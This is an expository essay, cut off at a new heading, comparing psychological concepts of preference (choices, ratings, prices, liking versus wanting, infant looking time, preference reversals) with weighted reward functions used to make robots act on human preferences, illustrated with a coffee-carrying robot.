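# Human preferences in psychology and in robotics, and when a weighted reward represents them well enough

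## Preferences, reward functions and weights

A home robot carrying a full mug of coffee past a person can pass quickly and close or slowly and wide, and it can spill the coffee or hit the person. The person will prefer some of these outcomes to others, and roboticists have a standard way of turning such preferences into something a machine can optimise. They measure a few properties of the robot's behaviour, multiply each measurement by a weight that represents its importance, and add up the results. The total is called a weighted reward, or linear reward. Psychologists use the word "preference" for several phenomena, including choices, liking, wanting and how long an infant looks at something, and none of these is obviously a sum of weighted measurements.

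### Terms

In the simplest sense, a preference is a person's ranking of one option above another. A utility function assigns each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. If someone would rather have the robot pass wide than close, a utility function for that preference could assign 1 to wide and 0 to close, or −26 to wide and −32 to close.

With a robot, the options are usually trajectories. A trajectory is the full sequence of the robot's states and actions on one occasion, including where the arm, the mug and the person were at each instant between the kitchen and the table, and what the motors did. A policy is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, define it as a mapping from each state to a probability distribution over actions, so one policy can produce many different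 trajectories. They score the trajectories first, then score the policy by averaging over the trajectories it produces.

The names of these scores vary from field to field. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error to collect a high score, a reward is strictly the number for a single step, and the total over a trajectory is the return. Utility theorists call the total a utility. Control engineers call it a cost and try to make it small. Many roboticists say "reward" for the total as well, and R has that meaning here:

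R = w1·f1 + w2·f2 + ... + wn·fn

Each f is a feature, a measured property of the trajectory, such as its duration or its smallest distance from a person. Each w is a weight, the number that multiplies the corresponding feature in the reward.

Suppose the robot can carry the mug along two trajectories. Trajectory A takes 20 seconds and passes 0.4 m from the person, while trajectory B takes 26 seconds and passes 1.0 m away. One feature is the duration, with a penalty of 1 per second. The other is how far, in metres, the robot's clearance falls short of 1 m.

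| Trajectory | Duration | Metres short of 1 m | Score at 5 per metre | Score at 20 per metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 s | 0.6 | −20 − 3 = −23 | −20 − 12 = −32 |
| B | 26 s | 0 | −26 | −26 |

A is 6 seconds faster than B but has 0.6 m less clearance. If each second has a weight of 1, the two tie when clearance is weighted at 10 per metre. A wins at 5 per metre, and B wins at 20. The weights act as an exchange rate between seconds and metres, so only their ratio affects the ranking. Doubling both weights doubles every score but leaves the order unchanged. Shi and Knox (2026) rely on this in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* when they treat the weights as a vector in which only the direction matters.

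A robot uses a motion planner to act on its weights. *Scale feedback* is a method of learning weights from graded answers, and *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) treats the planner as a function that takes a set of weights and returns the highest-scoring path. If A and B were the only paths through the room, the planner would return A for any closeness penalty below 10 per metre and B for any penalty above it.

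Choosing the features in the example took a good deal of judgement, before any weights were set. The second feature is the shortfall from 1 m, so a pass at 3 m scores no better than a pass at 1 m. It also depends only on the closest moment. Many robotics papers, including *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), instead compute features at each state and sum them along the trajectory. This suits duration, but summing a closeness penalty makes a slow pass at 0.4 m worse than a quick one at the same distance. Some people would agree with that ranking, but others would much rather the robot passed them slowly.

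The two features also leave out spilling and hitting someone. A robot that hurries by at 1.0 m in 15 seconds and empties the mug onto the carpet scores −15, better than A or B with either weight. Knox and colleagues list missing attributes among the common errors in reward design, since outcomes that a reward function does not measure do not affect the reward. Each of these outcomes would need its own feature or some other treatment.

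Roboticists have built systems very close to this one. In *Physical Interaction as Communication* (2021), a robot arm carries a cup of coffee near a person, who trades off the length of the path, the height of the coffee above the table and the robot's distance from the person. The person pushes the arm when it goes wrong, and the robot revises its weights. In one illustration, the person does not want the coffee carried over a laptop, and the robot learns to go around the laptop after four corrections.

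### Three things that roboticists call a preference

In one common usage, a preference is a person's answer to a question such as "which of these two trajectories is better?" *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) defines a preference query as a set of trajectories from which the person picks a favourite. Mehta and Losey (2022), in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, ask the person to rank the whole set. They treat preferences as one of several kinds of input, because people can also guide the robot arm through the task by hand or push it while it is moving.

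Roboticists also use "preferences" to mean the reward they infer from such answers. *Asking Smarter Questions*, for example, refers to the human's "true preference weights", which the robot has to estimate. Estimating them requires assuming, as *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) states explicitly, that the human has some consistent internal ordering of trajectories, which a reward function could in principle capture.

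An inferred reward also ranks trajectories that the person never judged. Suppose the person picks B over A. In the two-feature reward, this implies only that the penalty for closeness is more than 10 per metre, so penalties of 20 and 100 both fit the answer. Now add a trajectory C, which also keeps 1.0 m away but takes 40 seconds. At 20 per metre, A beats C, with a reward of −32 against −40. At 100 per metre, A's reward drops to −80 while C's stays at −40, so C beats A. The person has expressed no view about C, but a robot that settles on either weight will act as if they had.

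The designer may also set a requirement before anyone has answered a question, such as that the robot must stay at least half a metre from people. This requirement rules out A whatever the weights are. Some motion planners take a minimum distance as an input, and roboticists have described these limits as user preferences too. Many such requirements express functional preferences, which are preferences for the robot to do its task without failure, for example without colliding. Preferences about how fast, how close or how gently it does the task concern its manner.

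These usages are easy to confuse. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues showed 15 licensed drivers pairs of simulated drives and inferred from their choices how much weight each driver gave to four features: staying in lane, keeping speed, heading straight and avoiding collisions. Most people would call avoiding collisions a requirement, but here it had a weight that depended on which drives a participant picked, and the method required only that the weight not be negative. This is harmless in a simulation, but when a robot carries a hot drink down a hallway, someone has to decide whether avoiding collisions with people should be a weighted term at all.

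When a robot misbehaves, it matters whether the error is in the user's answers, the inferred reward or a limit set by the designer. Users can answer by mistake, and Katz and colleagues include occasional errors in their model of the person. The inferred reward can be wrong even if every answer was sincere, because it extends to trajectories that nobody has compared. The designer can also set the wrong limit, and asking the user more questions will not fix that.

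### Why engineers chose weighted sums

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use highway driving as an example. A driver wants a safe following distance, a reasonable speed, distance from pedestrians and the curb, not too many lane changes, and perhaps the middle lane. A reward function for driving needs weights that set exactly how these trade off, and Abbeel and Ng, though competent drivers, did not believe they could specify them. In their experience, engineers adjusted the reward by hand until the behaviour looked right. Abbeel and Ng proposed to start from an expert's driving instead and use inverse reinforcement learning, which *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, only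 the weights are unknown.

The sum also makes average scores easy to calculate. Because R is linear, a policy's average score equals the weights times its average features. A robot that takes A half the time and B half the time averages 23 seconds and 0.3 m of shortfall. At 5 per metre, its average score is −24.5, midway between the two options' scores of −23 and −26. Abbeel and Ng point out that two policies with the same average features get the same score under any weights. A robot that matches the expert's average features therefore performs as well as the expert, even if nobody learns the expert's weights.

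Ng and Russell (2000) had already used linearity this way in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It let them handle very large or infinite sets of states and find the reward by linear programming, a standard and efficient way to optimise a linear quantity under linear constraints. Shi and Knox likewise turn each answer to a comparison into a flat cut through the space of possible weights, which makes sense only for a linear reward.

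People can also interpret a weighted sum. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites realism and interpretability as reasons for the linear form. Its example is traffic control, where the features might be commute time, speed, acceleration and the gap between vehicles. In the home, someone who sees the weights "5 per metre, 1 per second" can object that a metre of clearance is worth more than five seconds of waiting, but would find it much harder to object to one parameter of a neural network.

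Ng and Russell argued, in Shi and Knox's summary, that linear rewards, which are weighted sums of features, are generally sufficient, provided that the features capture any nonlinearity. *Impatient Bandits* (2023), a work on recommender systems, gives the example r = z1² − 3·z2 + 6·z1·z2. This reward is not linear in z1 and z2, but it is a weighted sum of the five features z1, z2, z1², z2² and z1·z2, with weights 0, −3, 1, 0 and 6. Similarly, if a person minds a robot's speed only when the robot is near, speed multiplied by closeness can be a feature.

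The claim that a linear reward is "generally sufficient" is vague, though, because it is trivially true with enough features. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) points out that any reward in a two-player game is linear if there is one feature for every pair of actions the players can take. The weights are then just the full table of rewards, and every entry has to be learned. There is less to learn only if a few well-chosen features can replace the table. Whether they can depends on the task and the person, so it can't be proved algebraically. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skanda Vaidyanath's walk-through of the Ng and Russell paper, is more guarded than Shi and Knox's summary. It says the linear form may fail to express some reward functions, which is why the algorithm lets solutions break some constraints for a penalty.

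A more flexible formula doesn't make up for a poor list of features either. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* points out that any finite list excludes some possible rewards, whether a linear sum or a neural network combines the features. Mehta and Losey call the linear form a "structural bias" and train a neural network directly on the robot's states, because robots will meet tasks whose features nobody programmed. Katz and colleagues kept their four features, let a network learn a fifth from each driver's answers, and tested the result on 75 further comparisons. Prediction improved by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers. The exception was the driver whose choices the original four features already predicted best. The study was small and covered a single traffic scene, but it suggests that the same short list can be nearly complete for one person and clearly inadequate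 for another.

An incomplete sum may still be good enough to use. Abbeel and Ng consider a true reward that equals a weighted sum plus some error, and show that their algorithm then falls short of the expert by at most an amount on the order of the largest error in any state. This guarantee is reassuring when the sum is slightly off everywhere, but it offers little when the sum is badly wrong in one situation, such as when the coffee is scalding and the person in the hallway is two years old. Whether a weighted sum is close enough therefore depends on the preferences it represents and how it will be used.

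## Finding out which kind of preference is meant

Suppose the robot carries the mug past someone at a distance of 0.4 m. The person steps back as it comes close, then smiles when the coffee arrives. When a researcher asks them later, they choose the slower, wider route over the one they saw, and they rate the one they saw 3 out of 4. Psychologists use all these observations as evidence of preferences, but they infer different things from each. A robot whose weights are fitted to smiles may therefore behave differently from one whose weights are fitted to choices.

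### Choices, ratings and prices

The simplest measure is a choice. An experimenter offers two or more options, records which one the person takes, and infers that the person ranks it at least as high as the others. A single choice does not show how much better the person considers that option, or how they would rank options the experimenter did not offer. The choice also depends on what the person believes, so someone who picks the close route because they think the mug is empty has not accepted that route for a mug of hot coffee.

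A person rates one option at a time by giving it a number, usually for how much they like it or would like to have it. Researchers use the ratings to infer how strongly the person likes each option as well as how they rank the options. But the units are arbitrary. One person's 3 may be another's 2, and the step from 1 to 2 may be larger than the step from 3 to 4. People also lose nothing by rating carelessly, which is one reason economists often ask for a price instead.

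Willingness to pay is the largest sum that a person would give for an option. Researchers often measure it with the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which rewards honest answers. Suppose someone says that a butterscotch candy is worth $2.00 to them. A computer then draws a random amount. If it draws $3.50, the person receives the money, and if it draws $0.50, they receive the candy. A dishonest figure can't improve their outcome, but it can leave them with the option they like less. Because the answer is in dollars, researchers can compare the candy's value with that of goods outside the experiment.

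Hascher, Desai and Krajbich (2021), in *Incentivized and non-incentivized liking ratings outperform willingness-to-pay in predicting choice*, tested whether prices predict choices better than ratings do. In the first of two experiments, 183 people who had been told not to eat for three hours valued snack foods on a scale from 0 to 4 and then made 300 choices between pairs of them. One group rated the foods, another rated them knowing that they might receive the higher-rated of two foods drawn at random, and a third gave prices. A further 223 people did a similar task online. Hascher and colleagues had expected the ratings with a food reward to predict choices best, but those ratings did no better than the plain ones, and the prices did worse than both.

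They suggest several reasons why prices might mislead. Some people treat the procedure as an auction and bid low, and others report what the food costs in a shop. A price of $0 is also ambiguous, since it can mean that the person would take the food for free or would rather not have it. The experiments used cheap snacks, so they don't settle what happens when a mistake is expensive. But they do suggest that using dollars doesn't by itself make asking people to price a metre of clearance more trustworthy than asking them to rate a few passes.

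### Liking and wanting

The neuroscientist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish liking a reward, which is the pleasure of it at the moment of receiving it, from "wanting" it, which they write in quotation marks to mean the pull that the reward, or a cue for it, exerts on behaviour. Berridge recalls in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) that they had shared the everyday assumption that wanting and liking go together, until their experiments on rats in the late 1980s changed their minds.

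To measure liking, the experimenters put a taste directly into the animal's mouth and recorded its facial reactions. Rats, monkeys, apes and human infants all lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones. To measure wanting, they recorded whether the animal approached a reward, how fast, and how hard it worked to get it. *Lateral hypothalamus, nucleus accumbens, and ventral pallidum roles in eating and hunger* explains why the first method matters. In most other tests, including how much an animal eats and which food it chooses, the animal has to go and get the food, so the result mixes wanting with liking.

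*The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) reviews evidence that wanting and liking can occur separately. In the 1980s, many researchers believed that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. Berridge and his colleagues used a neurotoxin to remove 98–99% of the dopamine from two reward-related regions of rats' brains. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued any other reward. Yet when the experimenters put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats did. They could also learn to dislike a sweet taste, which they showed by gaping.

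An experiment in the opposite direction gave a matching result. *Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) describes mice with a mutation that raised the dopamine between their nerve cells by 70%. In a runway with a sweet reward at the end, they left the start box sooner than ordinary mice, paused less often and needed fewer trials to learn the task. Their facial reactions to sugar showed no more liking than those of ordinary mice.

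Evidence from humans supports the same conclusion. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which depletes dopamine, gave normal liking ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were apathetic about getting them. In a study of cocaine users that Robinson and Berridge describe, participants could press one button for saline or another for a dose of cocaine too low to feel. They reported that both buttons were worthless and delivered only saline, but they pressed the cocaine button more. An experimenter who counted presses would have recorded a preference that the participants denied having.

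The gap also appears without drugs or brain damage. In *Lusting while loathing* (2010), people who had failed to win a prize were willing to pay more for it than people who had won it, but were more likely to trade it away once they got it. *Wanting, liking, and preference construction* (Dai, Brendl and Ariely, 2010) found a similar split with photographs of faces. Men rated attractive male faces as pleasant to look at, but showed no greater desire to keep looking at them.

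Some neuroscientists dispute the interpretation. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) proposes that a single specification of a reward in the brain makes an animal both work for the reward and feel something on receiving it. The paper calls the dissociation only "apparent" and treats the effects attributed to wanting as conditioned approach behaviour. Cannon and Palmiter (2003), in *Reward without Dopamine*, found that mice that could not make dopamine still chose sugar water over plain water. This complicates any simple reading of the rat experiments, because choosing the sweeter drink evidently does not require the same mechanisms as setting out to find it.

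Robot designers don't need to know which brain mechanism explains these results. Whatever the mechanism, how hard someone pursues a thing and how much they enjoy it can change independently, and engineers often have data only on the pursuit. If a person calls the mug robot ten times a day, a designer can infer from the log that they want coffee, or perhaps that they like summoning a robot, but not that they enjoy the way it passes them in the hall.

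### Time spent in a place or looking at a picture

Researchers often measure an animal's preference by how long it stays in a place. In a typical place test, an experimenter gives an animal a drug or food in one compartment and nothing in another, and later lets it move freely between them. If it spends more time where it received the drug or food, the experimenter infers that it has learned to associate that place with a reward. But the animal has to approach the compartment and stay there, so the objection to eating tests seems to apply here too. The time may reflect wanting, liking or both. An animal might also stay because the other compartment frightens it.

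Infant researchers use "preference" in a sense further from the everyday one. They say an infant prefers one picture to another if it looks at that picture longer. From this they infer that the infant can tell the two apart, and often that it has learned something about one of them. They do not usually infer that the infant likes the picture it looked at longer more than the other.

Even the direction of the difference is hard to interpret. The psychologists Hunter and Ames proposed in 1988 that infants look where there is still something to learn. An infant keeps looking at a picture until it has taken it in, which shows up as a familiarity preference, and then turns to whatever is new, which shows up as a novelty preference. The timing of the switch depends on the infant's age, how complex the picture is and how long the infant has seen it. *Making Sense of Infant Familiarity and Novelty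 Responses to Words* adds that infants who process familiar words faster probably switch sooner, and notes disagreement over whether infants pass through a stage of looking equally at the familiar and the new.

An experimenter therefore can't always say in advance which result to expect. In *Very young infants learn abstract rules in the visual modality*, infants watched sequences of dog pictures that followed a pattern, such as two of the same dog and then a different one. At test they saw new dogs, some in the old pattern and some in a new one. The experimenters predicted that infants who had learned the pattern would look longer at one kind of sequence, but didn't predict which, because nobody had shown these sequences to such young infants before, even the "familiar" sequences contained new dogs, and earlier studies of rule learning had found preferences for both kinds. *What's in a Looking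 Time Preference?* reports that opposite results are common even among studies of the same ability.

Extra trials can sometimes show whether infants prefer what is new or what is familiar. *Infant categorization as a dynamic process linked to memory* added trials to find out which had driven looking in its first tests. These trials paired a plainly new item with one closer to what the infants had already seen. Infants who first saw the new item beside an untypical, "peripheral" item spent 68% of their looking time on the new item in that trial and 58% in the next, both reliably above half. Infants who saw the trials in the opposite order spent 56% and 55% on the new item, and neither figure reached statistical significance. The evidence for a novelty preference was therefore fairly good for one group and weak for the other, although both groups had the same task.

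An average difference of zero is also hard to interpret. *Untangling brain and behavioural measures of visual statistical learning* (2026) followed infants across three ages and found no reliable difference at any age between how long they looked at new and familiar pairs of images. The infants may not have learned the pairs, or some may have looked longer at the new pairs and others at the familiar ones, so that the differences cancelled out. Counting glances with a camera on a home robot presents the same difficulty, because people stare at machines that worry them as well as ones that delight them.

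### Lasting traits

Some preferences are supposed to last for years. The usual example is risk preference, a person's general readiness to take risks. Researchers infer this trait, which should appear across many situations, from questionnaire answers, from how often someone does risky things such as drinking heavily, or from what they do in a gambling task. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, collected 358 such measures covering 579,114 respondents and found that stability over time varied notably, both between types of measure and among measures of the same type.

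Measures of the same trait should agree with each other. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* (2025) cites 0.5 as the minimum correlation. *Stability of Risk Preferences During COVID-19* compared two tasks and two questionnaires. The tasks were choosing among gambles and pumping up a virtual balloon that may burst. The questionnaires correlated at 0.69, but the tasks correlated at only 0.21, and neither task correlated with either questionnaire at more than 0.15. Restricting one questionnaire to its questions about money raised its correlation with the gamble task only to 0.18.

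Such a trait may still exist despite these numbers, since a single session of balloon-pumping may be a noisy measure of it. But the numbers do make it unwise to apply a score from one situation to another. For example, someone who gambles boldly for small sums has not thereby agreed to a higher risk of being scalded.

### Hausman's four concepts

Philosophers have tried to put the word in order. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, finds four main concepts in English usage.

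An *enjoyment comparison* ranks two things by how much someone enjoys them. Hausman's dog prefers ground beef to dry dog food in this sense. A *comparative evaluation* is a judgement that one thing is better than another. It is partial if it uses one criterion and total if it covers every consideration the person thinks relevant. Someone may judge the close route better for speed and worse for safety, and must weigh the two to reach a total evaluation. *Favouring* means giving something an advantage, as when a university gives some applicants a better chance of admission. A robot that always gives way to children favours them, regardless of what anyone enjoys or judges to be better. In a *choice ranking*, a person prefers soup to salad if they take the soup when they know they face that choice.

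Facial reactions and liking ratings fit the first concept fairly well, and choices and prices fit the last. Infants' looking times and the cocaine users' button presses fit none of the concepts well. The users did not enjoy the cocaine or judge it better, and they thought both buttons gave saline, so they did not know they were choosing between cocaine and saline.

Hausman argues that by "preferences" economists mostly mean total comparative evaluations, which cover everything that moves a person to choose one option over another, and that they are right to use the word this way. Economists predict what people will do from their preferences, their beliefs and the options open to them. If preferences left out something that moves a person to act, such as a moral commitment, the predictions would fail whenever that commitment affected the choice. Preferences in this sense can include concern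 for others, so they need not match what benefits the person.

Hausman also distinguishes preferences from choices. In *Taking Preferences Seriously* (2013), a review of Hausman's book, the economist Koen Decancq retells his main example. Romeo finds Juliet apparently dead and takes poison. She is alive and he could have eloped with her, so he has chosen death over a life with her. He did so because he had a false belief about his options, not because he preferred death. In *Mistakes about Preferences in the Social Sciences* (2011), Hausman also concludes that preferences are open to rational criticism and are not mere matters of taste. A user's answer to the mug robot can therefore be sincere and still rest on a mistake about the mug.

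Hausman separates preferences among options from preferences among their properties and consequences. He treats multi-attribute utility theory, which values an option by its attributes, as a model of how people get from preferences among attributes to preferences among options. A weighted reward in robotics does the same for trajectories. Decancq objects that Hausman's model explains preferences among options by relying on preferences among attributes, whose origin still has to be explained.

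### Three critics and Hausman's reply

In *What Preferences Really Are* (2018), the philosopher Erik Angner argues against Hausman that economists neither use nor should use a concept of total comparative evaluation, and that preference in economics needs no explicit definition. He reads Hausman as committing economists to the view that people form every preference by combining a great many partial evaluations. He argues that economists' practice shows little sign of this view and that cognitive science has fairly conclusively refuted it.

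Hausman replies that "total" describes what a preference takes into account, not how the person arrived at it. Someone can form a total evaluation on a whim and abandon it after a moment's thought. He agrees that nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of everything. Economists assume one because the assumption works tolerably well in limited situations, such as choosing from a shortlist of cars. His reply answers the complaint about psychology better than the one about definitions. If a model predicts well, economists may not need to agree on what its central term refers to.

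Johanna Thoma defends a version of the view that preferences are choices, actual or hypothetical. She starts from the fact that ordinary preferences depend on context. She might like coffee better than tea, yet drink tea before an important meeting to keep her nerves steady. Decision theory needs preferences that hold in every context, so its options have to include every detail that matters, such as the meeting and her nerves. She argues that people don't have mental attitudes to options described in such detail, so the preferences in decision theory can't be mental attitudes. She handles cases like Romeo's by describing the options as the person believed them to be.

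Hausman replies that people's actual choices are no more finely described than their attitudes. An observer who has seen Thoma drink coffee one day and tea the next may still be surprised by what she drinks when she has a sore throat. He treats independence from context as an idealisation on either view. He also argues that describing a hypothetical choice already ascribes a state of mind, because it says what someone would choose if they believed they had the option. And people often care about things they will never get to choose. A voter doesn't choose who wins an election, but predicting their vote requires knowing whom they want to win.

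Likewise, a person's past choices between routes help predict a new one only if the designer knows what about those routes mattered to them.

Francesco Guala describes preferences as dispositions that depend on beliefs, and argues that people, committees, animals and robots can all have them. Hausman accepts this and limits his own account to human preferences.

### Where a robot's objective differs

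All these senses of preference differ from a weighted reward in what gets ranked. *We'll give you what you want* (Abdel-Keream, Bessler and colleagues, 2023), which presents a formal model of user preferences for service robots, starts from the question "Would you like coffee or tea?" If nobody has made either drink yet, the options are two imagined situations, one in which the person drinks coffee and one in which they drink tea. A situation includes its circumstances, so a person may want cold drinks on a summer day and hot ones with cake. A weighted reward instead ranks trajectories, and only by their features, so a baby asleep in the room doesn't affect the score unless a feature records it.

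Another difference is that Hausman's total evaluations only rank options, while a weighted reward also represents how strongly one is preferred to another. The gaps between its scores matter when outcomes are uncertain. With a penalty of 20 per metre, routes A, B and C from the earlier example score −32, −26 and −40. A policy that leads to B half the time and C the other half averages −33, so always taking A is better. If C scored −36, the ranking would stay the same, but the mixed policy would average −31 and beat A. A person's ranking of the three routes fits both sets of scores, so choosing between them requires evidence about the strength of the person's preferences or about their preferences between gambles.

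A ranking can be called "total" because it covers every consideration or because it covers every pair of options. A weighted reward covers every pair, since it scores every trajectory and any two can be ranked or tied. But it covers only the considerations on its list of features. People often care about things that no designer listed, and they have no view about many pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes gaps in preferences that a person could close in exactly one way by reflecting or learning more, gaps that they could close in several ways, and gaps that they can't close because they can't compare the advantages on a common scale. A robot's score doesn't show which of these applies. Abdel-Keream and colleagues avoid the problem by using a partial order, which can leave two situations unranked.

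A designer also has to decide whose preference the weights represent and write that down separately, because the formula doesn't record it. The mug robot may pass one person while bringing coffee to another, and the two may rank the routes in opposite orders. The owner and the designer may have views too. On Guala's account, the robot itself could count as preferring the close route, but that would not be evidence that any person does.

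Finally, preferences change, though economists assume that they stay roughly constant during the period under study. Wanting is less steady. Robinson and Berridge describe it as rising in bursts when a cue appears, and stress or hunger can strengthen it. A robot's weights stay the same until someone or something updates them. People's answers can also shift with the wording of a question, which is a separate problem from a change of mind.

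### Combining liking, wanting and approving

If each measure captures only part of what a person cares about, a designer might combine several. In *Acknowledging Human Preference Types to Support Value Learning*, Nandi (2018) proposes a reward that combines liking, wanting and approving. Liking is experienced pleasure, which a robot would estimate from facial expressions, body language or questionnaires. Wanting is whatever triggers action, which the robot would infer from behaviour. Approving is what people think they should do, which they would state as a number for each situation. The robot would turn each of the three into a separate reward function, put them on a common scale and combine them.

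Nandi's example is Bob, who is on a diet but has a sweet tooth.

| Situation | Liking | Wanting | Approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob sees sugar and eats it | 5 | 20 | −10 |
| Bob sees sugar and resists | 0 | −20 | 5 |
| Bob sees no sugar and eats none | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A robot that learns from behaviour alone uses the middle column and concludes that Bob should eat the sugar. Adding the three columns gives the same answer, with totals of 15, −15 and 5. For the situation without sugar to score highest in a weighted sum, approval would need more than five-thirds of the weight of each of the other two. Bob's face and behaviour don't determine that ratio. Putting the three parts on a common scale doesn't determine it either, because choosing the scale also sets the weights.

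Nandi also considers rules that are not weighted sums. One uses the lowest of the three scores if that score is below −5. Otherwise, it uses the approval score if approval is negative and the average of all three scores if it is not. This rule picks the situation without sugar, since each of the other two has a very low score on at least one count. Nandi wants any rule to respect unanimity, so that a situation that is better on all three counts gets a higher total, and claims that this rule does. As stated, it doesn't, because a situation with scores of −4.5, −4.5 and −1, where the last is approval, gets a total of −1, while one with −4, −4 and 1 is better on every count but gets the average, about −2.3.

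In the winning situation, Bob also never sees the sugar, which a household robot could arrange by hiding the biscuits. Bob approves of not eating sugar, but the table doesn't show whether he approves of a robot that hides his food.

Nandi's proposal is a sketch without experiments. Its most usable suggestion may be that when the measures disagree, the robot can take this as a sign that at least one of them is wrong, and ask the person. Someone who steps back from the mug robot but rates the pass 4 out of 4 may be polite, may have stepped aside to help, or may like the robot and still want more room. Asking takes a few seconds, while using a formula would mean guessing which explanation is right.

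### What each observation supports for the mug robot

In the table below, route A is the robot's pass at 0.4 m and route B is its slower pass at 1.0 m. The table assumes that the person knew the mug was full and hot. If they didn't, even the claims in the middle column are doubtful.

| Evidence | Claim it can support | Claim that needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A smile when the mug arrives | The person enjoyed something at that moment, possibly the coffee | They enjoyed the way the robot passed, or would choose the same pass again |
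| A step back as the robot approaches | At that moment, they acted to get more room | They would wait six seconds longer for that room, or they dislike the robot |
| A choice of B over A | They rank B above A, so in the two-feature reward the closeness penalty is above 10 per metre | How strongly they prefer B, or how they rank a route nobody showed them |
| A rating of 3 out of 4 for A | They like A more than passes they rated lower on the same scale | They like A more than another person who rated it 2, or would choose it over B |
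| A stated rule, such as "never closer than half a metre" | They approve of keeping that distance, and may mean it as a limit that no saving of time can offset | They would keep to the rule in every situation, or other people in the home agree with it |

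## Testing whether a preference survives a change in the question

Suppose the person in the hallway picks route B over route A, but then rates each route separately and gives A the higher score. In the two-feature reward, the choice implies a closeness penalty above 10 per metre, while the ratings imply one below 10. No single weight fits both answers, and a designer who asks only one of the questions won't discover the conflict.

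Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking about a preference should give the same ranking. Two questions are equivalent if an honest person with a fixed ranking would have to give matching answers to both. For example, choosing between two things is equivalent to naming a selling price for each, because a person should want more money for the one they prefer. Anyone who represents preferences with a weighted reward assumes procedure invariance, since a trajectory has the same score however the question is asked.

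When the principle fails, psychologists often describe the preference as constructed, meaning that the person forms it while answering, so the way of asking affects it. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic illustrates this with an old story about a baseball umpire who says that pitches are nothing until he calls them. His review of two decades of experiments mostly supports the view that preferences are constructed.

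### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Psychologists had noticed that people choosing between bets attend mainly to the chance of winning, while people pricing bets attend mainly to the amounts of money. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, reasoned that the right pair of bets should therefore make people contradict themselves. They paired bets that were very likely to win a little with bets that might win a lot. One pair, with the amounts in dollars, was:

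| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 35/36, to win $4 | 1/36, to lose $1 | $3.86 |
| Long shot | 11/36, to win $16 | 25/36, to lose $1.50 | $3.85 |

The expected value is the average result over many plays. For the safe bet it is (35 × 4 − 1 × 1)/36, and for the long shot it is (11 × 16 − 25 × 1.50)/36. Lichtenstein and Slovic stated the amounts in points, with 400 points where the table has $4, and later researchers used the same pair of bets in dollars. Braga (2003), in *Preference Reversal*, gives the long shot's chance of winning as 9/36, which must be a slip because 9/36 and 25/36 don't add up to 1.

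Fourteen male undergraduates worked through six such pairs. Each student chose a bet from every pair three times, heard his earlier choices before the last round, and knew that his last choice was binding. He then named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, also three times, under the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which rewards sellers for stating their true price. Finally, he played for points, which the experimenter converted into a payment of between 80 cents and $8.

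Eleven of the fourteen students chose the safe bet from at least one pair and then put a higher price on the long shot. Six of the eleven did so every time they had chosen the safe bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic pooled the results for the six pairs, so they give no separate count for the pair in the table. Across all pairs, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher in 27 of 84 cases, and chose the long shot but priced the safe bet higher in only 4. In a larger experiment with similar bets and imaginary money, 127 of 173 students priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

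Careless answers don't explain this lopsided result. If both questions measured the same ranking and were equally prone to error, mistakes would produce the two combinations about equally often. Lichtenstein and Slovic also considered a model in which the two questions had different error rates, and found that it couldn't fit their data, whatever share of people preferred the safe bet.

The experimenters then tried to talk eleven of the fourteen students out of their answers. Six changed at least one answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only when the experimenter described how he could keep taking their points indefinitely. Suppose a student prices the long shot at $5 and the safe bet at $3.80, but says he prefers the safe bet. The experimenter sells him the long shot for $5, swaps it for the safe bet, and buys that back for $3.80. The student again owns neither bet but has lost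 $1.20, and the experimenter can repeat the trades. The last two students understood this and kept their answers. One student explained that his view of a bet changed when it "wasn't being compared with something".

Most of the contradiction seems to come from the prices. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, concluded that people weight payoffs more heavily when pricing a bet than when choosing one. Both the payoff and the price are in dollars, so people start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, but not far enough. As Slovic reports, only 10% of the reversals in the 1990 study came from people ranking options in a circle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. The other 90% involved a failure of procedure invariance, meaning that people's preferences changed with the way they were asked. Overpricing of the long shot accounted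 for nearly two-thirds of all reversals. A related experiment replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, and the rate of reversals fell from 41% to 24%.

The problem also occurs outside gambling. Tversky and colleagues offered people $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. People chose the earlier payment 74% of the time, but 75% of the time they put a higher price on the later one. If the same explanation holds for preferences about robots, people will give time more weight when asked "how many extra seconds would you wait for more room?" than when asked to pick a route.

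### Real money and practice

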